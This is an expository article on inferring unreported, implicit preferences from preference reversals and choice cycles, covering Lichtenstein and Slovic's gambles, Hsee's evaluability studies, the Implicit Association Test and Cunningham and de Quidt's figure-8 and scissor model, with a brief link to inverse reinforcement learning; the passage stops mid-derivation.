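# Inferring Unreported Preferences from Inconsistent Choices and Evaluations, and the Lessons for Learning Human Values

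## Background: reading preferences from choices and ratings

Economists, psychologists and builders of machine-learning systems try to infer what people want from what they do. This is easy enough when a person's decisions are consistent, but often they aren't. People choose one gamble and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. Students playing employer offer more to one job candidate when they see two side by side, but more to the other when each student sees only one. *Implicit Preferences* (Cunningham and de Quidt, 2022) proposes reading some of these conflicts as traces of a second preference that the person does not report. Its leading example is a hiring manager choosing between a man and a woman, who picks the woman whenever the two hold the same degree and the man whenever their degrees differ.

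### Revealed preference and choice cycles

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring preferences from choices. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) defines one bundle of goods as "revealed preferred" to another if a shopper buys it when the other was affordable. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice and drop mental states from the theory. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), and philosophers still argue over whether a preference is a state of mind that causes choices or just a compact description of them.

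Whether the data are choices or ratings, the usual aim is to infer a utility function, a rule u that gives every option a number such that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 represents the same preferences as 300, 7, 1. Such a function exists only if the preferences are complete (for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C).

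A choice cycle breaks transitivity. Suppose someone strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which makes u(A) greater than itself.

The classic argument that cycles are also irrational is the money pump. In the encyclopedia's version, a stamp collector with the cycle above walks into a shop with stamp A. She pays 10 cents to swap it for C, 10 more to swap C for B, and 10 more to swap B for A. She has stamp A again but is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. The argument assumes that stamps and money combine into packages she can compare, and that at every step some payment is small enough for the swap to be worth it.

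Some choices appear inconsistent only because of how the options are described. The encyclopedia describes a polite dinner guest who takes nothing when the basket holds only one last apple, but takes the apple when the basket also holds an orange. Her choices seem contradictory if both options are recorded as "an apple", but in both cases she wants to leave the last piece of fruit for somebody else. Consistent choices are also limited as evidence. Da Silva and Bonini point out that a finite set of choices may fit several different orderings, and someone who takes A from a tray of A, B and C has not revealed a preference between B and C.

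### Choosing, valuing side by side, valuing alone

Researchers can also ask people for a value, such as a price, a salary or a rating. In joint evaluation, a person sees two or more options together and values each. In separate evaluation, a person sees one option and values it alone. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, call this the mode of evaluation. They treat it as a matter of degree, since someone viewing a second house will remember the first. They distinguish mode from scale, which is the type of answer a person gives, such as picking one option, naming a price or rating attractiveness. Both mode and scale can change the order in which a person ranks the options, though neither should if one utility function determined all of the person's answers.

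The best-known case comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between paired bets. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each for. Every pair had a "P bet", with a high probability of a modest win, and a "$ bet", with a lower probability of a large win. In one pair, the P bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the $ bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The expected values are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94.

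The students chose the P bet about half the time. Yet 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 of them never made it.

Nobody in that experiment actually gambled, so the subjects may have answered carelessly. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore ran 14 more men individually, using a roulette wheel and real winnings. Each man answered in three rounds and was reminded of what he had said before. Six of them still reversed in every pair where they had chosen the P bet, and five did so in some pairs. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, in a replication that included bets with negative expected value.

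They also tested whether random slips could explain everything. Their model assumed that people truly prefer the P bet with some probability p, the same in both tasks, and that they misreport at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. The value of p(1 − p) can be calculated from the observed frequencies of the four possible answer patterns, and it fell between 0.27 and 0.32 in the three experiments. But p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. The model comes closest when p is one half, but slips should then produce both kinds of reversal equally often. In the first experiment, 42.5% of the answers combined choosing the P bet with pricing the $ bet higher, and 3.1% showed the opposite reversal. The model is crude, since it gives everybody the same p and the same error rates, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to slips.

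Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this to people using different procedures for the two tasks. Someone setting a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts downwards, usually too little. Someone choosing has no such starting point and can compare the bets feature by feature. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. Across pairs, the relative size of the possible win correlated with how often students priced the $ bet higher (.55) but not with how often they chose the P bet (−.03). The size of the possible loss influenced choices but not prices.

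When the experimenters confronted 11 of the 14 roulette players with their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so after hearing how a money pump would work on them, and two refused to change anything. A transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available shows how someone who refused could lose points. One student chose the safer of two bets three times in a row, but in his final bids he priced it at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550, let him trade it for the safer one he preferred, and buy that back for 400, gaining 150 points each round.

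The gambling experiments changed the scale and the mode together, because people chose between pairs of bets but priced bets singly. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) varied only the mode. Hsee asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer for a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Every student answered on the same scale, the salary they would pay. Those who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200 on average. Those who saw only one offered the experienced candidate $26,800 and the high scorer $32,700 on average. The $2,000 gap in joint evaluation was statistically weak (p = .1), but the gap in separate evaluation and the overall reversal were not.

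Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Students know what a 4.9 means, but they have little idea whether 70 KY programs is a lot until they compare it with 10. So a hard-to-judge attribute counts for little in separate evaluation and for more in joint evaluation. An attribute with only two values, such as whether a vase is broken, is often easy to judge alone.

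If that is right, giving people the missing knowledge should eliminate the reversal, and in one experiment it did. Hsee and colleagues report a study in which 202 students priced two CD players, one with lower sound distortion and one that held more discs. Some students knew only that less distortion is better, while others also learned the range of distortion on the market.

| What students knew about distortion | Mode | Low-distortion player | High-capacity player |
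|---|---|---|---|
| Less is better | Joint | $228 | $204 |
| Less is better | Separate | $212 | $256 |
| Less is better, plus the market range | Joint | $222 | $186 |
| Less is better, plus the market range | Separate | $222 | $177 |

This reversal occurred because the students couldn't tell what .01% distortion meant, not because they had a hidden desire for disc capacity. Other reversals are harder to classify. Hsee and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment on a dispute between neighbours. When participants compared two settlements directly, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Evaluability can explain this too, if equality is easy to judge alone and $600 is not. But the results are equally consistent with people resenting the neighbour's larger share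 and overruling that resentment only when they can see that it would cost them $100.

In *Deciding Inconsistently*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2023) argues against treating either separate or joint evaluation as the true measure of preference in such cases. Separate evaluation hides important attributes, while joint evaluation can exaggerate differences that hardly affect anyone's later experience.

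### Implicit attitudes and the Implicit Association Test

Psychologists who look for attitudes that people don't report have mostly relied on timing rather than choices. An implicit attitude, as Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, use the term, shows up in actions or judgments that an automatic evaluation controls without the person's awareness. Their Implicit Association Test, or IAT, makes two sorting tasks share the same two keys:

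1. The person sorts names, for instance flowers with the left key and insects with the right.
2. The person sorts words, pleasant ones left and unpleasant ones right.
3. Names and words alternate, so flowers and pleasant words share a key.
4. The person relearns the names with the keys swapped.
5. Names and words alternate again, and now insects and pleasant words share a key.

The score is the difference in average response time between the two combined tasks. In the first experiment, 32 students were about 167 milliseconds slower when insects shared a key with pleasant words. The test also found a difference between Black and white names among white participants who described themselves as unprejudiced, and it became famous for this use.

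In the first experiment, IAT scores correlated only weakly with the same students' questionnaire answers, at .19 on average. The test might capture something self-report misses, or, as Greenwald and colleagues acknowledge, there might have been little variation to correlate because nearly everyone likes flowers. The test's usefulness therefore depends on whether scores predict behaviour, which researchers have disputed for well over a decade. *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence*, a critical reanalysis of two influential studies, could not confirm that scores predict what individuals will do. For racial attitudes and stereotypes, a review by the test's proponents put the average correlation with behaviour and judgments at .236, and a rival review put it at .148. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) attribute most of that gap to different rules about which results to include.

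The largest of these reviews, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), pooled 217 research reports and 36,071 participants. Greenwald co-wrote it, yet it found an average correlation of only about .10 for the standard test, or 1% of the variation in behaviour. The estimated range for results in this field was wide, from −.14 to .32, and a small group of studies with the most suitable methods averaged .37. Half of all the studies had 40 participants or fewer, far too few to detect a correlation of .10. IAT scores and self-reports each added some predictive power to the other, in about equal amounts. The test therefore probably measures something real about groups of people, but it is a poor guide to any one person.

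Kurdi and colleagues also found that the IAT predicted deliberate behaviour about as well as spontaneous behaviour. This fits poorly with the idea that implicit attitudes escape awareness and control, and they suggest that people may have more insight into these attitudes than psychologists had assumed.

Cunningham and de Quidt avoid this problem by defining "implicit" in terms of ordinary decisions. They call a preference for an attribute implicit if the attribute's influence grows as it is mixed with other attributes. The manager who favours men only when the candidates' degrees differ fits this definition, whether he is unaware of the preference or knows about it and wants to hide it.

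### Why inconsistency matters to a machine that learns from people

A reward function describes what an agent values by assigning numbers to states of the world and to actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. This is attractive because nobody has to write down everything a person cares about, which nobody can do for most human purposes.

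In its simplest form, the method assumes that people act optimally. It then cannot account for a choice cycle, for the same reason that a utility function cannot, at least as long as the reward from an option does not depend on the alternatives. A common fix is to assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. But if the data contain equal numbers of choices of A over B, B over C and C over A, each option is chosen as often as it is rejected, so the best fit assigns all three the same value. The stamp collector, who would pay for each of those swaps, would be modeled as indifferent among the three stamps.

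Conflicts between choices and prices cause a similar problem. An algorithm trained on the students' choices in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment would infer that they were almost evenly divided between the two kinds of bet. If it were trained on their prices instead, it would infer a strong preference for the $ bet, which the students priced higher in 88% of the comparisons.

How a learner should handle an inconsistency depends on its cause. If it is noise, more data will average it out. If it is a systematic error, like the misjudged CD players, the learner should correct for it, which requires knowing which answer was wrong. If it is evidence of a second preference, averaging or correcting would erase something that the person acts on but has not reported. We cannot tell these cases apart from behaviour alone, because many combinations of values and errors provably fit the same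 behaviour equally well. Any method that claims to find a second preference therefore needs assumptions about how people decide. Cunningham and de Quidt's central assumption concerns how an attribute's influence changes when the options also differ in other ways.

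## How a cycle of choices identifies an implicit preference

In Cunningham and de Quidt's hiring example, each applicant has either an MBA or a PhD. The manager picks the woman when the degrees match and the man when they differ, so his choices form a cycle: the woman with an MBA beats the man with an MBA, who beats the woman with a PhD, who beats the man with a PhD, who beats the woman with an MBA. On a square with the women at the top corners and the men at the bottom, MBAs on the left and PhDs on the right, the arrows from winner to loser trace a figure 8.

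No utility function can represent these choices, just as none could represent the stamp collector's. Her stamps were simply three different things, and a cycle among options with no further structure shows only that one stable ranking did not produce the choices. But applicants have several attributes, so we can also ask which attribute the manager treats differently from one comparison to the next, and in which direction.

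### The utility formula

The model gives each attribute one of two values, +1 or −1. Here a man is +1 and a woman −1, and a PhD is +1 and an MBA −1. The choice of signs is arbitrary. If some applicants had law degrees, a researcher would have to group the degrees into two classes or analyse them two at a time.

The utility of a target x, seen next to a comparator z, is

u(x, z) = v(x) + Σ x_i κ_i θ_i(x, z)

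where

- v(x) is the explicit value of the target, which does not depend on the comparator;
- x_i is the target's value on attribute i, either +1 or −1;
- κ_i (kappa) is the direction of the implicit preference for attribute i: +1 if it favours the value coded +1, −1 if it favours the other value, and 0 if there is no such preference;
- θ_i(x, z) (theta) is the influence of that implicit preference in this comparison;
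- Σ means that the implicit terms for all the attributes are added together.

The explicit part v can be any function. For instance, the manager may value PhDs in women and MBAs in men. The implicit terms are more restricted because they are added together. This separability assumption excludes, for example, an implicit preference that applies only to men with PhDs.

In a choice between two options, each is the other's comparator. The manager picks x over z when u(x, z) is greater than u(z, x).

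So far the formula could fit almost any behaviour, because θ could take a different value in every comparison. Cunningham and de Quidt add two assumptions to prevent this.

**Equivalence** means that an attribute's influence depends only on which attributes differ between the two options. Gender therefore has the same influence in a choice between a man with an MBA and a woman with a PhD as in a choice between a man with a PhD and a woman with an MBA. Across the manager's four choices, the influence of gender takes only two values: θ_direct when gender alone differs, and θ_mixed when the degrees differ too. Equivalence also means that shared attributes cancel out of a choice, because they add the same amount to both options.

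Under the dilution assumption, an implicit preference for an attribute that differs between two options has at least as much influence when further attributes also differ. Likewise, an implicit preference for a shared attribute has at least as much influence when further attributes are also shared. Cunningham and de Quidt illustrate this with a woman who has a PhD from Harvard. An implicit gender preference has the least influence when her rival is a man with a Harvard PhD, more when he has a Harvard MBA, and more again when he has a Yale MBA. Gender is also diluted when he has a Yale PhD, but the assumption does not rank this case against the Harvard MBA, because neither set of differences contains the other.

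One reason to expect Dilution is that a manager who wants to hide a preference for men can point to the degree when the candidates' degrees differ. *Implicit Preferences Inferred from Choice* (Cunningham and de Quidt, 2016), an earlier version of the theory, used a narrower assumption, betweenness, which covers only attributes on which the options differ. That is enough for choices, since shared attributes cancel.

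### The four choices in numbers

Suppose the manager explicitly values a woman 1 unit more than a man and has no preference between the degrees. He also has an implicit preference for men, so κ = +1 for gender. Its influence is 0.1 when only gender differs and 1 when the degree differs as well. The implicit preference adds θ to the man's utility and subtracts θ from the woman's, so it moves the gap between them by 2θ. Setting the explicit value of a man at 0 gives these results:

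| Choice | Influence of gender | Woman's utility | Man's utility | Manager picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with MBA or man with MBA | 0.1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | Woman, by 0.8 |
| Woman with PhD or man with PhD | 0.1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | Woman, by 0.8 |
| Woman with MBA or man with PhD | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Man, by 1 |
| Woman with PhD or man with MBA | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Man, by 1 |

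So the formula can produce the figure 8. A researcher who sees only the choices, and none of these numbers, also needs to know whether anything else in the formula could produce it.

### Adding up the choices

Each choice can be written as an inequality on the winner's utility minus the loser's, with every quantity left unknown. κ is the implicit gender preference, and κ_degree is a possible implicit preference between degrees.

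1. Woman with MBA over man with MBA: v(woman, MBA) − v(man, MBA) − 2κθ_direct > 0
2. Man with MBA over woman with PhD: v(man, MBA) − v(woman, PhD) + 2κθ_mixed − 2κ_degree θ_degree > 0
3. Woman with PhD over man with PhD: v(woman, PhD) − v(man, PhD) − 2κθ_direct > 0
4. Man with PhD over woman with MBA: v(man, PhD) − v(woman, MBA) + 2κθ_mixed + 2κ_degree θ_degree > 0

Now add them. Each applicant wins once and loses once, so every explicit value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and they all cancel. The degree terms cancel as well, because the MBA wins one of the mixed choices and the PhD wins the other. What is left is 4κ(θ_mixed − θ_direct) > 0, or

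κ(θ_mixed − θ_direct) > 0

In the numerical example, the four margins of 0.8, 1, 0.8 and 1 add up to 3.6, which is 4 × (1 − 0.1).

Dilution implies that the bracket cannot be negative. The product is positive, so κ must be +1, and the manager has an implicit preference for men. This holds whatever he explicitly thinks of each of the four applicants and whatever implicit preference he has about degrees. The argument requires one person with stable preferences to have made all four choices, since otherwise the explicit values could differ between lines.

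Cancelling the degree terms depends on Equivalence, and Cunningham and de Quidt warned in 2016 that a figure 8 can mislead without it. For example, a manager with no implicit gender preference might explicitly favour women by 1 and MBAs by 2, and implicitly favour PhDs. He picks the woman by 1 whenever the degrees match. If, contrary to Equivalence, his implicit preference for PhDs has an influence of 0.1 when the man has the MBA but 2 when the man has the PhD, then the man with the MBA beats the woman with the PhD by 0.8, and the man with the PhD beats the woman with the MBA by 1. These choices form the same figure 8, so it would be wrong to conclude from it that he implicitly favours men.

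Dilution matters even more, because the direction of the inference depends entirely on it. If mixing attributes reduced an implicit preference's influence, the bracket would be negative and κ would have to be −1. The same four choices would then reveal an implicit preference for women. For example, every margin in the table stays the same if men have an explicit advantage of 1 and an implicit preference for women has an influence of 0.9 in direct choices and 0 in mixed ones. The choices show that the manager's attitude to gender shifts when the degrees differ, but Dilution is needed to determine which of the two attitudes to call implicit.

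The inference also does not measure how strong the preferences are. An explicit advantage of 0.8 for women, with influences of 0 and 0.9, would again give identical margins. Cunningham and de Quidt note that θ can be set so that it is never negative without changing what the model can fit. Under that convention, the figure 8 shows that the explicit preference favours women, though not by how much, since the woman wins the direct choices despite the implicit preference against her.

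The choices in the cycle don't all have to be strict, because one strict choice is enough to make the sum greater than zero. This allows for an implicit preference without an explicit one. Cunningham and de Quidt suggest that framing may be an example. Someone might be indifferent between two descriptions of the same gamble, but always take the one with the more attractive description when the gambles differ. They also imagine a shopper who picks the diet version when both sodas are the same brand and the sugary version when the brands differ. Both examples are conjectures about where figure 8s might occur.

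### Why the options must be nearly balanced

Suppose the hiring manager, who was indifferent between an MBA and a PhD, instead explicitly values a PhD q more than an MBA, with the other numbers unchanged. The winning margin stays the same when both candidates have the same degree. When the degrees differ, the candidate with the PhD gains q, so the man with the PhD now wins by 1 + q and the man with the MBA wins by only 1 − q.

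| Choice | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same degree (both choices) | Woman, by 0.8 | Woman, by 0.8 | Woman, by 0.8 |
| Woman with MBA or man with PhD | Man, by 1 | Man, by 1.5 | Man, by 2.5 |
| Woman with PhD or man with MBA | Man, by 1 | Man, by 0.5 | Woman, by 0.5 |

Once q exceeds 1, the cycle disappears. The manager ranks the woman with the PhD first, then the man with the PhD, the woman with the MBA and the man with the MBA. This ranking perfectly fits an ordinary utility function in which he cares about the degree first and prefers women after that. His implicit preference for men is as strong as before, but none of his choices reveal it.

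The explicit gender preference has to be moderate too. If g is the woman's explicit advantage, a figure 8 appears only when

2θ_direct < g < 2θ_mixed − |q|

where |q| is the size of the degree gap, whichever degree it favours. With the example's influences and no degree gap, g must lie between 0.2 and 2. Below that range the manager always picks the man, and above it he always picks the woman. The same implicit preference is present throughout.

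For this reason, Cunningham and de Quidt advise researchers to look at choices where people are close to indifferent, a condition they call ambivalence. A manager is unlikely to be torn between a bachelor's degree and a PhD, but he might be torn between a bachelor's degree with work experience and a PhD without it. A researcher can treat each package as one value of a single combined attribute, but then can't tell whether the degree or the experience was responsible for a result.

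Given the assumptions, and leaving errors aside, a figure 8 is evidence of an implicit preference. Its absence is only weak evidence against one, because a strong explicit preference about any other difference between the options will hide the cycle. Counting people who show figure 8s will therefore tend to miss some who have the preference.

### What a right triangle shows

A figure 8 takes four choices. The shortest cycle that says anything about direction takes three. Suppose the manager picks

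- the woman with an MBA over the woman with a PhD,
- the woman with a PhD over the man with a PhD,
- the man with a PhD over the woman with an MBA.

Cunningham and de Quidt call this a right triangle because two of the choices run along sides of the square and the third along its diagonal. The two sides must involve different attributes, here degree and gender, and the diagonal involves both.

Adding the three inequalities removes the explicit values again, but it leaves two terms:

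κ(θ_mixed − θ_direct) + κ_degree(θ_degree, mixed − θ_degree, direct) > 0

By Dilution, neither bracket is negative, so at least one of the two implicit preferences must be positive: the manager implicitly favours men, or PhDs, or both. The triangle doesn't determine which. The manager could even have an implicit preference against PhDs, if the one for men is strong enough to outweigh it. The man with the PhD lost to a woman when only gender differed, and the PhD lost to the MBA when only the degree differed. When both differed, the man with the PhD won, and either his gender or his degree could have been the reason.

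If a researcher assumes that only one attribute can carry an implicit preference, one triangle of choices is enough to identify it. In their 2016 paper, Cunningham and de Quidt give the example of a buyer who picks a silver Android phone over a gold one, the gold Android phone over a gold iPhone, and the gold iPhone over the silver Android phone. If implicit preferences can concern only the brand, this buyer implicitly prefers iPhones. If they can also concern colour, an implicit preference for gold would explain the choices equally well.

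A second triangle can settle the matter without that assumption. Suppose the manager also picks

- the woman with a PhD over the man with a PhD, as before,
- the man with a PhD over the man with an MBA,
- the man with an MBA over the woman with a PhD.

By the same reasoning, he implicitly favours men, or MBAs, or both. He cannot implicitly favour both PhDs and MBAs, so he must implicitly favour men. When the sums for the two triangles are added, the degree terms cancel because they have opposite signs, while the gender terms remain because they have the same sign. Cunningham and de Quidt call these parallel right triangles.

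Both triangles appear only if the manager prefers the MBA among women and the PhD among men, or is indifferent between the degrees in both cases. With q = 0.5 in the earlier example, he prefers the PhD among both women and men, so one of the triangles doesn't appear, though the figure 8 still does. The requirement is odd, but less so when there are more attributes. The two triangles can then come from different groups, such as Harvard graduates and Yale graduates, and the manager might well rank the degrees differently in each.

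The 2016 paper proves that if m attributes differ on the diagonal, identifying a single implicit preference takes at least 2^(m−1) triangles, so two attributes require at least two triangles, three require four, and four require eight. From each triangle, a researcher can infer only that at least one of m preferences points a certain way. To isolate one of them, the researcher needs a separate triangle for every combination of directions that the other m − 1 might take.

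Figure 8s can be ambiguous too. If the less mixed choices already differ on both gender and college, the cycle shows an implicit preference for men or for Yale, but not which. A second figure 8 that shows an implicit preference for men or against Yale would then show that the preference is for men. Researchers can therefore identify an implicit gender preference without asking anyone to choose between a man and an otherwise identical woman, which helps if that question would make a study's purpose obvious.

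Some three-way cycles don't reveal the direction of an implicit preference. For example, among a man with a Harvard PhD, a woman with a Yale PhD and a man with a Yale MBA, each pair differs on exactly two of the three attributes, and on a different two each time. No comparison mixes in more differences than another, so Dilution doesn't rank the comparisons. A cycle among these three shows only that some implicit preference exists.

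### The representation theorem

With two attributes and four choices, we can add the inequalities by hand and see what cancels. A real dataset may contain dozens of choices over many attributes, and overlapping cycles. Cunningham and de Quidt's main theorem states exactly which implicit preferences a set of decisions allows.

The theorem works by counting an attribute's wins and losses. For example, the attribute "man" gets two wins when the manager picks a man over a woman, one because the winner has the attribute and one because the loser lacks it. It gets two losses when he picks a woman over a man. When both applicants are men, it gets one win and one loss, which cancel.

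The next step is to find a cyclical selection, which is a set of decisions, with repeats allowed, in which every option wins as often as it loses. Any choice cycle qualifies. The step after that is to try to pair each win for an attribute with a loss for the same attribute. Losses dominate wins if a complete pairing exists where, in every pair, the attribute has at least as much influence in the comparison it loses as in the one it wins. Wins dominate losses if the reverse is possible.

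The theorem says that a proposed list of implicit preferences, one κ for each attribute, fits the decisions if and only if they contain no cyclical selection in which

- losses dominate wins for every attribute with κ = +1, and
- wins dominate losses for every attribute with κ = −1.

An attribute with κ = 0 has no condition to meet. Intuitively, someone who implicitly prefers men should not, over a full cycle, pick women where gender has a lot of influence and men where it has little.

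In the figure 8, "man" has four losses, all in direct choices, and four wins, all in mixed ones. Wins therefore dominate losses, which counts against κ = −1. "PhD" has two wins and two losses in mixed choices of equal influence, so they pair off in either direction and no value of κ_degree can compensate for a bad κ for gender. This eliminates six of the nine possible lists, those with κ = −1 or κ = 0 for gender. The remaining three all have κ = +1 for gender and leave the degree preference open.

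If every κ is 0, the theorem reduces to the familiar result that an ordinary utility function fits the choices if and only if they contain no cycles.

The proof starts by fixing a list of κs, which turns every decision into a linear inequality in the unknown explicit values and influences. κ records only a direction because, if it were an unknown strength, the formula would multiply two unknowns and the inequalities would not be linear. Equivalence and Dilution add more linear inequalities, such as θ_mixed − θ_direct ≥ 0. The list fits the decisions if some set of numbers satisfies all the inequalities.

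Motzkin's transposition theorem gives the condition for such numbers to exist. In the version in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Motzkin transposition theorem*, either a system of strict and weak linear inequalities of this kind has a solution, or some weighted sum of the left-hand sides cancels to zero, but not both. The weights must be non-negative, with at least one strict inequality given a positive weight. Such a sum would read 0 > 0, so it rules out a solution. Adding the three inequalities in the stamp collector's cycle gives this contradiction.

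Every unsolvable system contains a contradiction of this sort, though this is less obvious. Ball (2023), in *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities*, proves it by eliminating the unknowns one at a time. To eliminate x, he rewrites each inequality containing x as an upper or lower bound on x, and requires every lower bound to be no greater than every upper bound. The new inequalities don't contain x, and they have a solution exactly when the old ones did. Each is a weighted sum of old ones. When no unknowns remain, the result is a comparison between numbers. If that comparison is false, the weights that produced it are the ones the theorem guarantees. Ball first proves this for weak inequalities and then extends the result to strict ones.

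The last step is to translate the weights back into choices. The explicit values cancel in the sum only if every option wins as often as it loses, so the weights on the decisions form a cyclical selection. The influences cancel only if the weights on the Equivalence and Dilution inequalities offset the remaining wins and losses, so those weights form the pairing. Ball's proof also works when the numbers are restricted to fractions, so multiplying by a common denominator turns the weights into whole numbers, which are counts of how often to use each decision.

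For the figure 8 with κ = −1, the inequalities from the four choices add up to −4(θ_mixed − θ_direct) > 0. Multiplying the Dilution inequality by four gives 4(θ_mixed − θ_direct) ≥ 0. Adding these two inequalities gives 0 > 0, so κ = −1 is impossible.

The proof uses Equivalence and Dilution only to rank comparisons by how much influence implicit preferences have on them, and the theorem holds for any such ranking. For example, someone who thinks that implicit preferences have more influence under time pressure could rank comparisons by time pressure instead. With Equivalence and Dilution, the test needs no information beyond the options themselves.

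Checking a dataset can still be laborious. Each attribute has three possible values of κ, so five attributes give 243 lists of values. Cunningham and de Quidt found no general way to avoid checking every list, but a computer can check each one as a standard problem in linear inequalities.

### Patterns that would refute the model

If some implicit preference could explain any set of choices, finding one would mean little. The model does exclude some patterns. The simplest is the square cycle, which runs around the four sides:

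- the woman with an MBA over the woman with a PhD,
- the woman with a PhD over the man with a PhD,
- the man with a PhD over the man with an MBA,
- the man with an MBA over the woman with an MBA.

All four choices are direct. The candidates differ in gender in two of them, and the manager picks the woman once and the man once, with gender having the same influence both times. The same is true of the degrees. When the inequalities are added, everything cancels, leaving 0 > 0 for every possible κ. An implicit preference can explain why someone's attitude to gender changes between direct and mixed choices, but this cycle has no mixed choices, so dilution plays no part in the contradiction. If a square cycle appears, at least one of three assumptions is false: Equivalence, separability, or the assumption that the manager had the same preferences throughout and made no slips.

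Square cycles also provide a check on noise. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would produce a figure 8, in one direction or the other, one time in eight, and a square cycle equally often. A researcher who found both patterns at that rate would have little reason to treat the figure 8s as evidence of an implicit preference.

Another pattern that refutes the model consists of two opposing triangles. Suppose that among Harvard graduates the manager makes the choices in the first right triangle above, so that he implicitly favours men or PhDs. Among Yale graduates, he picks the man with a PhD over the man with an MBA, the man with an MBA over the woman with an MBA, and the woman with an MBA over the man with a PhD. Taken alone, the Yale triangle shows that he implicitly favours women or MBAs. An implicit preference for men and MBAs fits both of these conclusions, but it can't explain both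 triangles. The preference for men would have to gain more from mixing than the preference for MBAs does at Harvard, and less at Yale. Equivalence makes the gains the same at both colleges, so no list of κs can explain both triangles.

Sometimes the contradiction appears only when separate cycles are compared. Cunningham and de Quidt construct an example with four attributes, say gender, degree, college and whether the applicant lives locally. Among applicants from out of town, the manager picks women in direct comparisons and men when the degrees differ too, which reveals an implicit preference for men. Among local applicants, he picks men in direct comparisons and women when the colleges differ too, which reveals an implicit preference for women. Each figure 8 fits the model on its own, so a researcher who had collected only one would have reported an implicit preference with too much confidence.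 Together they refute the model, because κ for gender cannot be both +1 and −1.

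## How ratings, and conflicts between ratings and choices, identify an implicit preference

A figure 8 disappears when the manager cares too much about degrees, because his choices show only which candidate he picked. If he also proposes a wage for each candidate, the wages can change even when his pick doesn't. Cunningham and de Quidt apply their formula to any such evaluation, including willingness to pay, teachers' grades and judges' sentences, as long as it is clear which comparator the person had in mind. When the manager sees two candidates together and proposes a wage for each, each candidate is the other's comparator.

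The model assumes that higher utility always leads to a higher wage. For an individual manager, the method uses only the order of the wages, so the exact scale doesn't matter. For example, suppose a candidate with a utility of 0 gets $50,000 and each unit of utility adds $1,000.

### One target and two comparators

As in the figure 8 example, the manager explicitly values a woman 1 unit more than a man but implicitly prefers men. All the candidates in the current example went to Yale.

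| Target | Comparator | Influence of gender | Target's utility | Proposed wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with MBA | Woman with MBA | 0.1 | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | $50,100 |
| Man with MBA | Woman with PhD | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | $51,000 |
| Woman with MBA | Man with MBA | 0.1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | $50,900 |
| Woman with MBA | Man with PhD | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | $50,000 |

The man's proposed wage rises by $900 when the woman beside him has a PhD instead of an MBA. An ordinary utility function cannot explain this, because it gives him the same value whoever is beside him.

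Cunningham and de Quidt call this pattern a convex scissor. It consists of one target rated against two comparators, where the second comparator differs from the target in every way that the first does and in at least one more. The target's explicit value is the same in both ratings, so subtracting one rating from the other cancels it, whereas cancelling explicit values using choices requires a whole cycle.

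Unlike in choices, however, shared attributes don't cancel. We are comparing the man's rating in one comparison with his rating in another, and the attributes he shares with the woman may have a different influence in each. Someone who sees only his two wages therefore has to consider every attribute:

- **Gender** differs in both comparisons, and in the second the degree differs as well. By Dilution, gender gains influence, so an implicit preference for men would explain the rise.
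- **College** is the same in both comparisons. The man and the woman first share a college and a degree, then only a college. By Dilution, college loses influence, so an implicit preference against Yale would also explain the rise, because it would hold his wage down less.
- **Degree** changes from shared to different. Dilution doesn't determine whether its influence rises or falls, so an implicit preference in either direction could explain the rise.

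As with a right triangle, one scissor is enough only if we assume that a single, known attribute can carry an implicit preference.

### Parallel scissors

The last two rows of the table can rule out the other explanations. The woman with the MBA is rated against a man with the same degree and then against a man with a PhD, and her wage falls by $900. She has the same degree and college as the man in the first scissor, and her comparators change in the same way. An implicit preference about Yale or about degrees would therefore push both wages in the same direction. His wage rose and hers fell, so gender must be responsible.

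In symbols, the man's rise and the woman's fall give two inequalities. The terms for degree and college have opposite signs in the two, so adding the inequalities leaves

2κ(θ_mixed − θ_direct) > 0

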